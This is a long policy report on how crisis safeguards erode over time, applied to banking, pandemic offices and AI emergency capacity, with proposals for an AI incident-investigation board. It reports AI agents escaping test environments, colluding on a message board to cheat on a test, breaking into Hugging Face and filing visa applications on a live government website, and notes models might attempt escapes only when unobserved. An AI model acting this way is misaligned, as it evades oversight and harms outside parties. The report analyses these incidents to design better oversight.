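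GAO later estimated that the failures of SVB and Signature cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion, about 800 times the expected cost of $28 million. The earlier estimate could still have been right, because a one-in-800 chance of a $22.5 billion loss has an expected cost of about $28 million, ignoring any money the FDIC gets back. The law also may not have caused either failure.

But the figure was much less certain than it looked. For another part of the bill, CBO noted in a footnote that academic estimates of how much a 1% drop in a bank's capital ratio raises its chance of failure ranged from 5% to 60%, and it used a midpoint. CBO also counted only effects on the federal budget. It left out the harm a crisis does to workers and the benefit of cheaper loans in ordinary years, so its estimate couldn't settle whether the law was worth passing.

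### Why experience can't settle the argument

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion crisis from 3% to 2%. It saves an average of $1 billion a year (1% of $100 billion), so it breaks even. It would save twice what it costs if it cut the chance by two percentage points, but only half if it cut the chance by half a point.

Suppose two analysts disagree about whether the rule works at all. One thinks the yearly chance of a crisis is still 3%, and the other thinks it is 2%. They agree to watch what happens and then choose the figure that fits the record better. The table is based on the assumptions that both figures were equally plausible at the start and that each year is independent of the others.

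| Years of record | Crises expected at 3% | Crises expected at 2% | Chance of choosing the wrong figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 46% |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 15% |

Ten years of experience would make the analysts' choice barely more reliable than a coin toss, which would be wrong 50% of the time. Even after 1,000 years, they would choose wrongly about one time in seven. Cutting that to 5% would take about 2,600 years, and the rule, the banks and the economy would have changed long before then.

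Combining data from many countries helps less than you might expect. Fifty countries over 20 years provide 1,000 country-years, but a crisis like that of 2008 hits many of them at once, and the countries differ in much more than one rule. Researchers can learn more from the failures of individual banks, which are far more common than banking crises, but studies of those failures still produced the 5% to 60% range that CBO had to work with.

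### Four tests to apply beforehand

Since the results come too late, a decision to loosen a safeguard has to be judged on what officials could have known at the time. Four questions would help.

1. Did they measure the danger again? Showing that a rule is expensive isn't enough, because an expensive rule can still be worth its cost. Officials should estimate how the change affects the danger, and count it together with other recent changes.
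2. Was a substitute in place? They should be able to name the rule, office or person that will do the job from the first day.
3. Could they reverse the step in time? This means comparing how long it takes to rebuild the safeguard with how much warning a crisis gives. SVB's depositors tried to withdraw most of its deposits in two days, and it takes far longer than that to train an examiner.
4. Who reviewed the decision? The reviewer should neither gain from the change nor have an earlier decision to defend, and should publish the reasons.

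The end of the deposit-rate caps does fairly well on these tests. A commission and the Fed's staff had studied the question, Congress planned a six-year transition, and both sides argued in public. The change does worst on the second test, because supervisors weren't ready for the weak lenders.

Critics could fairly object that few crisis laws would have passed such tests when Congress wrote them. That is a good reason to review those laws when more is known, but removing a safeguard without evidence would repeat the mistake Romano criticizes.

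### How the four cases do

| Test | 2018 bank law | 2018 merger of the pandemic directorate | Emptying of OPPR, 2025 | 2026 capital proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger measured again | Partly | No public sign of it | No public sign of it | Partly |
| Substitute in place | Partly | Partly | For about six months | Partly |
| Reversible in time | Doubtful | In principle | Doubtful | Doubtful |
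| Outside review | Yes, but limited | None known | None known | Public comment |

The 2018 bank law is easiest to justify for banks with well below $100 billion in assets. Small banks had evidence that the rules burdened them heavily, and even a co-author of Dodd-Frank thought the old threshold was too low. The argument was much weaker for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, the group that CBO expected to fail more often. Congress still required periodic stress tests for these banks and let the Fed apply the stricter standards to them, but this protection depended on the Fed's willingness to be strict, and in 2019 it chose lighter rules. The loosening also proved hard to reverse, since even SVB's failure did not lead to tighter capital rules. Raising the threshold to only about $100 billion would probably have been a sound correction.

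The merger of the pandemic directorate had a sensible aim, but officials did not publicly justify it by saying that pandemics had become less likely. Most of the experts stayed, so the merged unit was a partial substitute for the directorate. Reversing the merger took almost three years, even though a president can do this without Congress. COVID-19 went from the first reports in China to shutdowns across the United States in under three months. The merger would have done much better on these tests if the White House had paid one salary to keep a senior health official.

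Of these cases, the emptying of OPPR was the furthest from a sound correction. Bird flu was spreading in dairy herds when the staff left, and the White House published no assessment of whether the country still needed them. Gerald Parker's small team was a partial substitute for about six months, and then nobody senior took over his work for about a year. If the White House had explained in January 2025 that three of its councils would share the work, and had named the people responsible, the change could have been a recalibration.

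The 2026 capital proposals went through the most open process of the four. Regulators estimated how much each main change would alter required capital, which let the Congressional Research Service add up the effects. The regulators also took public comments, voted on the record and published Michael Barr's dissents. But you can't tell from a 6% drop in a bank's required capital how much more likely the bank is to fail. The leverage ratio, the backstop to these rules, is already weaker.

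The cuts would also be hard to reverse quickly, because banks can pay out spare capital within months but may need years of profits to rebuild it. The Fed can order large banks to build an extra buffer when risks are rising, but it normally has to give them a year to do so, and it never used this power in the buffer's first decade. Reuters reported on December 1 that Michelle Bowman expected the final vote that month.

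### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

Romano's remedy for hasty laws is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless Congress passes it again. She suggests five or six years, long enough to learn what caused the crisis and what the law has done. Congress would write the criteria for judging the law into it, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. A panel of independent experts would then recommend keeping, changing or repealing the law. If the responsible committees did nothing, the panel's recommendation would go to a vote of the full House and Senate.

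In the late 1970s, 35 states passed laws to review their agencies in this way, and more than 20 still had some form of review when Romano wrote. She reports that studies of these reviews were broadly positive, though mostly not statistical. The reviews improved how some agencies worked and closed a few minor ones. Other states stopped the reviews because they took too much time and money. Most state agencies do work that reviewers can see every year, such as licensing, which is much easier to judge than protection against a rare crisis.

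John Coffee, whose theory predicts that industry will wear down crisis laws, objected that banks would dominate any sunset review. He also thought that officials usually soften excessive rules without one. Romano replied that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby too, and that banks would find it harder to control public hearings than an agency's rule-writing. She may be right about the hearings. But events since then support Coffee's view that rules get softened without a sunset review, since Congress and regulators have repeatedly loosened Dodd-Frank, which has no sunset clause. *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2024) still describes a "regulatory ratchet" in which each crisis adds new layers of rules, which fits the years after a crisis well but not the bank rules since 2018.

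The larger problem with a sunset is that the law expires if Congress can't agree to renew it. A six-year sunset on Dodd-Frank would have come due in July 2016, when Republicans controlled Congress and Barack Obama was president. Romano's procedure would have forced a vote, but it could not have produced a majority for renewal. The whole law could have expired, including parts that hardly anyone wanted to lose.

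Sunset clauses work better for safeguards with organized supporters. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created a three-year program to share insured terrorism losses with insurers. Insurers and property owners wanted to keep it, and Congress renewed it four times between 2005 and 2019, sometimes making insurers carry more of the risk. Even so, it lapsed for almost two weeks in January 2015. Few people outside government would have lobbied to renew OPPR, the White House pandemic office, so a sunset clause could have ended it without anyone deciding that it had failed.

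An expiry date can also become a formality. Romano cites the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the derivatives regulator that Congress created in 1974 with a time limit. Its authorization ran out in 2013, but Congress kept funding the agency and it continued to operate.

A scheduled review of a safeguard against rare crises is safer if the safeguard stays in force until Congress votes to change it. The review has to look for weaknesses as well as costs. A 1996 law already requires bank regulators to review their rules at least every ten years, but the aim is to find rules that are outdated or too burdensome. The Fed's plan to adjust its dollar thresholds every five years, which EconoTimes reported in December, would account for inflation and economic growth but would not involve checking whether banks near a threshold had become more dangerous.

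Officials can also put an expiry date on the loosening itself. In April 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted the bond market, the Fed let large banking groups leave Treasury bonds and their deposits at the Fed out of the leverage ratio for one year. Banks asked for more time, but the Fed let the relief end on schedule in March 2021, and the stricter rule returned without new rule-writing. Congress could have put a five-year limit on the 2018 threshold, after which the old standards would have returned for banks above $100 billion unless an outside review had found those banks safe without them.

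## What capacity for AI emergencies exists, and has any of it eroded?

The United States, Britain and the European Union all have some AI crisis capacity, meaning the ability to detect, manage and investigate an emergency caused by AI. The US federal government has lost some of this capacity since 2024. It gave up its right to information from AI companies, and its testing center stopped publishing results. It has also given some testing to security agencies, where outsiders can't judge how well it is going. Meanwhile, the EU and California have gained legal powers.

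### The American testing center

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Developers cooperate voluntarily, since the institute can't demand access to a model, delay a release or order a repair.

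The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the fall of 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change in terminology on September 29.

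The center has no statute of its own. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, complains in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the center is "not authorized by statute or appropriately funded". Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for the center, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The center's $10 million is about three cents per American, compared with 43 cents for the NTSB. The think tank IFP puts the center's funds for the year at about $15 million, because it also counts half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It estimates that even a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year.

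The center's leadership has been unstable too. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November the head of NIST was also the center's acting director.

Support for a stronger center is unusually broad. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed that it could use more money, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for the center. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the center into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's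 sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought that was too little and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. An authorization only permits spending, so the center would still need an appropriation every year. Congress created OPPR, the White House pandemic office, in the same way and never fully funded it.

### Testing in secret

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that created a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyberattacks. He gave the job to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), who also decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. The NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. The order also set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

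A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the Commerce Department's center over national security concerns. In *CAISI Letter*, Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the center keep publishing where possible. He supported the NSA's role but pointed out that the center's public tests had exposed security flaws in Chinese models, which helped American companies avoid them.

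There is a good argument for keeping some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a power company's network could help an attacker. The NSA has far more money and many more cyber specialists than a $10 million center, so the government may know more about these dangers than it did in 2024. But the classified process covers only cyber abilities, and a model could also cause an emergency by helping someone make a pathogen. CISA is in a weaker position than the NSA because it lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025.

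In early November ABC News reported that the Commerce center was still not publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that political staff might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money, though such access did not protect the White House pandemic directorate in 2018.

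The center did release draft guidance on November 24 on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI, and invited comments until February 22, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Such guidance helps other testers, but the public can't learn from it how a particular model performed. The White House's framework for reviewing advanced models was also unpublished in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release so that Congress could use it in writing legislation.

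### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models with the developers' consent. The government set it up in 2023 within its science and technology department, without passing a statute. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart, and it has one of the largest teams of AI safety specialists in any government. It could probably give ministers good advice in an emergency, but it has no power to make a company act on it.

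The EU has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission with more than 100 staff, applies the act to the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. The office is much harder to abolish than its American and British counterparts, because both the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to change the act.

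### Who has to report an incident

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption to critical infrastructure. California adopted a similar requirement in September 2025 with SB 53, and New York followed that December with the RAISE Act.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
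| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

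California's choice of the Office of Emergency Services to receive companies' AI incident reports is promising. The office handles wildfires and earthquakes, so it has trained staff on duty all year and doesn't depend on AI incidents to stay in practice, though it has much less experience with AI. The law keeps the reports out of public records, and the first anonymized summary is due in January 2027, so outsiders don't yet know how many incidents companies have reported or what the state did about them.

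California's law could also miss useful warnings. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that models under test had reached computer systems outside their test environments. Companies might not have to report such near misses under the law, whereas the NTSB learns a great deal from small accidents.

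### The White House accord

Those disclosures helped lead to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

The two-page accord has four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it independently. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

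The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The original text had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had put under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and agreed on dates. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that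 the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies have no deadline for the audits themselves. The auditors may also start work a month before the standards exist. A company that sets its own standards can set them low or break them, as Silicon Valley Bank did with its limits on interest-rate risk.

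In an emergency, the accord would mainly help by improving information inside the companies, because its audit reports go to company directors. The task force gives officials a regular way to reach those companies. At the December meeting, the two sides discussed recent AI discoveries about cryptography and repeated the government's view that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But the task force exists by the president's decision, and its chair already has a demanding job. Its announced work is mostly outreach. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, public interest and religious groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies among those it would consult.

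### What has changed since January 2025

| Date | Change | Stated reason | Effect on capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI | Removing barriers to innovation | Fell |
| February 2025 | Britain renamed its institute and changed its priorities | Concentrating on security and crime | Grew for emergencies |
| June 2025 | The Trump administration renamed the US institute and gave it new tasks | Ending overregulation and helping American companies compete | Little immediate change |
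| June 2026 | Trump gave classified cyber testing to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA | National security | Moved, with less public information |
| 2025–2026 | The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems | Technical standards were not ready | Growth delayed |
| 2025–2026 | The White House and some in Congress tried to override state AI laws | One national standard instead of 50 | No loss so far |

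The clearest loss is the requirement that developers of the largest AI models report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. President Biden imposed it in an October 2023 executive order, using the Defense Production Act. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later, before the Commerce Department had finished a proposed rule requiring quarterly reports. California's law partly replaces the requirement, but developers send those reports to a state agency.

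That same week, the administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which could have investigated a major intrusion involving AI.

The new names did less damage than critics feared. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, it said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and it started a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Excluding bias could hurt people whom AI systems treat unfairly, but the changes made the institute better suited to emergencies.

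In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The renamed center was to assess foreign models and resist burdensome rules abroad, but it kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It published a test of a new DeepSeek model as late as May 2026. Its serious problems, the loss of two directors and the halt to publishing, began only in April 2026, ten months after the renaming.

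EU lawmakers agreed to delay most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but they did not change the duties on developers of the most capable models. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure, and the start date for these rules moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies that sell these systems therefore get longer before they have to report serious incidents under the act.

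Attempts to override state AI laws have mostly failed. A budget bill would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes his 2026 proposal to Congress, which would replace state AI laws with a national policy and create no new regulators. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a broader bill that combined national safety rules with limits on state laws, but those limits went too far for most Democrats, leaving the bill almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

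New York weakened its law before it took effect. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted rules similar to California's, and she signed the bill only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to that state's law and cut the fines by 90%. The industry had lobbied against the stricter version.

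### Built before a disaster

Congress passed Dodd-Frank after millions of people had lost homes or jobs, and created OPPR, the White House pandemic office, after COVID-19 had killed about a million Americans. But governments built most of their AI crisis capacity because experts warned of future harm. No AI disaster has yet approached the scale of the 2008 financial crisis or COVID-19, so the bodies set up to handle AI emergencies have never had the public support that such a crisis creates.

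A unanimous committee, the White House science director and a leading AI company all favor a stronger testing center, yet Congress gives it only $10 million a year. Few voters would notice if that amount stayed the same. The accord also suggests that public concern has a limited effect without a disaster. Alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control brought six companies to the White House, but the result was promises and no new federal law.

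AI companies are in a different position from banks after 2008. A center that tests models with their developers' consent puts little burden on those companies and may reassure their customers, so OpenAI can easily support it. That support would be a less reliable sign of the center's future if Congress gave the center power to stop a release.

Building early also has some advantages. Lawmakers have more time to think than they do in a panic, and no party yet has to defend its handling of an AI catastrophe. OPPR suffered from its link to the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, whereas Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee could still vote together for the testing center. But nobody has seen these arrangements work in a major AI emergency, so outsiders might not notice until after an agency had lost the staff or information it would need.

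## How could capacity for AI emergencies be made to last?

The most promising approach is to have a small permanent body that must do certain work every year, such as investigating minor AI incidents, and to fund it by a formula that its own head can't reduce. No design would stop a determined president from weakening such a body, but a good one could slow the damage and make it easier to see. Members of Congress proposed several useful powers in 2026, though the most ambitious bill would give these powers to an office with no budget of its own. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

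### Who investigates AI incidents now

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environments and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents used a shared message board to try to cheat on their test, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI missed several chances to spot this, the first in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board.

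GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says the investigation's limited scope left important questions open. California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that those rules make companies investigate incidents themselves and place no specific duty on providers of AI systems to report what they find.

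In October, Anthropic revealed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House task force on AI then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it asked a senior Pentagon official to design a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

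### An accident board for AI

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a body much like the National Transportation Safety Board. The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would have a staff of engineers and digital forensics experts. It would study near misses as well as successful attacks, without assigning fault.

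The near misses would help the board survive by giving investigators work between disasters. But the board would mainly review hacks by AI agents that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face's systems might not count as either. That description also leaves out cases where a model helps someone make a pathogen.

In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a new cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). If the board were created by statute, an administration could not end it with a memo, as it could the Cyber Safety Review Board. But a statute might not keep the board staffed, since the White House pandemic office (OPPR) had one and did not stay staffed.

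*Beyond Training* (2026) gives the main reason for a separate investigator, which is that companies tend to suppress reports when they investigate themselves, and regulators tend to politicize them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) goes further and proposes letting a government agency order AI companies to fix the weaknesses it finds, which would make its findings harder to ignore. But an investigator that only makes recommendations, like the NTSB, would probably last longer. Another agency would then have to turn those recommendations into rules.

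Such a board would also need people who would object to losing it. Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, reports that in November two senators announced an aviation safety deal at an event held by relatives of the victims of the 2025 collision near Washington. The head of the pilots' union pressed for more. Lawmakers had been working since the spring on a compromise covering 50 NTSB recommendations. Known AI breakouts have mostly affected companies and government agencies, so there is no similar group of bereaved families.

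Senator Mark Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026 might create a different constituency. Developers would have to give the NSA access to an advanced model at least 21 days before release, and operators of critical infrastructure could test the model's effects on their systems. A power company that used this testing service every few months would have a reason to defend it.

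The bill's other parts look less durable. A new AI Risk Board would operate under the law on advisory committees, and agency heads would choose its members, so they could pack it with people who agree with them. The bill would also set up a database of AI incidents, but reporting would be voluntary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk, because someone has to work out what caused each incident.

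### Auditors, emergency orders and the office behind them

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed outside auditor, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The auditor could see unredacted records at any time. If the auditor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

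The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A preliminary order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing it would require a new finding. "Catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This is a sensible way to use expiry dates because the power to issue orders remains after each one ends.

The office that would run the system is its weak point. A new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors, receive incident reports and write several sets of rules within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this position in one line. The bill authorizes no money, grants no special hiring powers and allows very few fees. According to LawAI, an earlier draft would have authorized $100 million a year for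 the Commerce Department's existing testing center and moved the center out of NIST.

OPPR began with a similar mismatch between its duties and its budget. The consequences could be worse here, because without an under secretary nobody could license new auditors. The under secretary could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers. An unsympathetic official could therefore exempt companies by rule, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

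There is disagreement about whether private auditors are the right choice. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argues that they can adapt faster than a federal regulator. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the checking first, because no mature private market exists yet, and gradually hand it over to private auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five leading developers, a government team might be faster and more independent.

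Private auditors have an advantage in durability because a president can't dismiss them and they would lobby to keep the requirement that gives them work. But they would depend on the companies they judge. The accounting firm KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank's accounts a clean report about two weeks before the bank failed, although its job was to check the accounts, not to predict a run. The FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report every year on whether AI auditors were independent of the industry.

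Trahan's office also argues that sharing enforcement with state attorneys general keeps the federal government from being a single point of failure. However, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including incident reporting. If the federal office lost its staff, states could still enforce the federal rules but couldn't write replacements.

### Response teams, reserves and exercises

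Proposals for emergency responders are less developed. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to add AI to the standards and toolkits of existing incident response teams. In October 2026, according to Hoefer, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Existing cyber teams stay in practice by handling ordinary attacks, but CISA has shrunk, and a cyber team wouldn't know how to handle an AI-assisted disease outbreak.

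Many specialists in advanced models work for companies that might have caused the emergency, so a government would need some independent ones. The EU already has a cybersecurity reserve of private security firms under contract to help governments in a major attack. An AI version could sign up university researchers and groups such as METR, and settle their contracts and security clearances in advance. The FDIC's rapid growth after 2007 shows that a small core staff can expand, but the FDIC also had the money to hire.

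CISA ran tabletop exercises on AI incidents with companies in 2024. Exercises keep people in practice and expose gaps, but those gaps can go unfixed, as they did after the 2019 flu exercise. An exercise would do more good if the law required a public list of the problems it found, with a named official responsible for fixing each one.

| Proposal | What it protects against | What could still go wrong | Closest precedent |
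|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation board | Closure by memo; lack of practice | President dismisses members; staff leave | NTSB, Chemical Safety Board |
| Licensed private auditors | Loss of government examiners | Auditors please their clients; licensing office empties | Company auditors |
| Fees on developers | No appropriation | Head does not spend the money; Congress cuts the fee | FDIC, CFPB |
| Reserve specialists | Slow hiring in an emergency | Nobody keeps the list current | FDIC after 2007 |
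| Regular exercises | Loss of skill | Nobody acts on the findings | 2019 flu exercise |
| Reports to several governments | One office closing | Federal law overrides the states | States' lawsuit over CFPB funding |

### A worked design for an incident board

A stronger board could start from Markey's bill and change the parts most likely to fail. The figures here are illustrative.

An investigative body would find out why an AI incident happened, publish the facts and recommend changes. It would not license or fine companies. Developers would have to preserve the evidence that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools an agent used. Otherwise a company could delete its logs before anyone opened a case.

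The board would have to open a case whenever an advanced AI system acted on outside computers without permission and without a person's instruction. It would also have to open one if such a system contributed to a death, a serious injury or $10 million in damage. Officials could decide how deeply to investigate each incident, but they couldn't keep the caseload low by calling incidents unimportant. The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications would both qualify.

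Employees could report near misses in confidence, as pilots do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the FAA, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes directly to their regulator.

Suppose a full investigation takes four people nine months, or three investigator-years, and a brief inquiry takes one person a month.

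| | Quiet year | Busy year |
|---|---|---|
| Full investigations | 2 | 10 |
| Brief inquiries | 40 | 60 |
| Investigator-years needed | 6 + 3.3 = 9.3 | 30 + 5 = 35 |

A core of 20 investigators could handle the quiet year's work in about half their time, but would need a reserve of 15 for the busy year. In a quiet year, they could spend the other half running exercises and helping other countries. The NTSB, for example, supports more than 200 foreign aviation investigations alongside over 1,000 domestic cases.

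They should also spot-check developers' logs, because a year with few reported incidents may not have been safe. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that reports of escapes would fall if models stopped trying to escape, but also if they learned to try only when nobody was watching.

The NTSB costs about $350,000 per employee ($145 million for 416 people). At that rate, a 40-person board, including lawyers and other staff, would cost $14 million a year. Another $6 million for computing, the reserve and higher salaries would bring the annual budget to $20 million. The law would raise that sum each year in line with wages and divide it among the largest developers according to their AI spending. A company with 30% of that spending would pay $6 million. If it had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, its share would be less than 0.2% of its average annual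 AI spending.

The Treasury would collect the money and transfer it on a fixed date, without waiting for the board's head to request it. The head therefore couldn't shrink the board by asking for less, as the CFPB's acting director did with that bureau. In an emergency, the board could borrow another $20 million from the Treasury and repay it from later fees, much as the FDIC can. A narrow majority in Congress could still cut the fee.

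Since the *Slaughter* ruling of June 2026, anyone designing the board has to assume that a president can dismiss any member at will. The law could still stagger the members' terms and limit each party to three seats, but the work shouldn't depend on either rule. Members would vote on causes and recommendations. A career chief investigator would open the required cases and publish the facts within 12 months, even if the board had too few members to vote. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations within about two months of the Washington collision and finished its investigation in about a year, so the deadline is demanding but realistic. Courts might object if the chief used subpoenas with no board members to supervise.

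If a hostile president dismissed all five members on the first day and nominated nobody, the board could no longer issue recommendations, but cases would continue. If the president then froze hiring and investigators left as fast as the CFPB's staff did, 12 of the 20 would remain after 18 months. That would be just enough for a quiet year but barely a third of the number needed for a busy one.

The law could require at least 15 investigators and a report to anyone whose systems an AI agent had breached. A company like Hugging Face could then sue for an overdue report, and it would have a better claim to standing than anyone has to sue over OPPR. The lawsuit might take most of a year, and more staff could leave in the meantime.

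Other governments would provide some backup. Developers would send each incident report to the board, to allied governments and to any state that asked for it, so California could pursue a case that the federal government had dropped. Congress could also investigate, since a president can't dismiss a committee. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants such inquiries to examine systemic failures and lead to regulation. House Democrats signaled in early December that they planned to investigate AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). But committees have many other duties and often divide by party.

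A more careful opponent would be harder to stop. The president could order a loyal chief investigator to submit short, uninformative reports by every deadline. The staff count and budget would look healthy, and outsiders might notice the missing information only if a state or a breached company published a fuller account.

### The case against a lasting body

AI changes so quickly that a law meant to last could protect against the wrong danger. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers later had to add rules for general-purpose models. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the act would not cover them. A permanent board could have the same problem if it were filled with experts on escaping agents and the next emergency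 was a disease outbreak.

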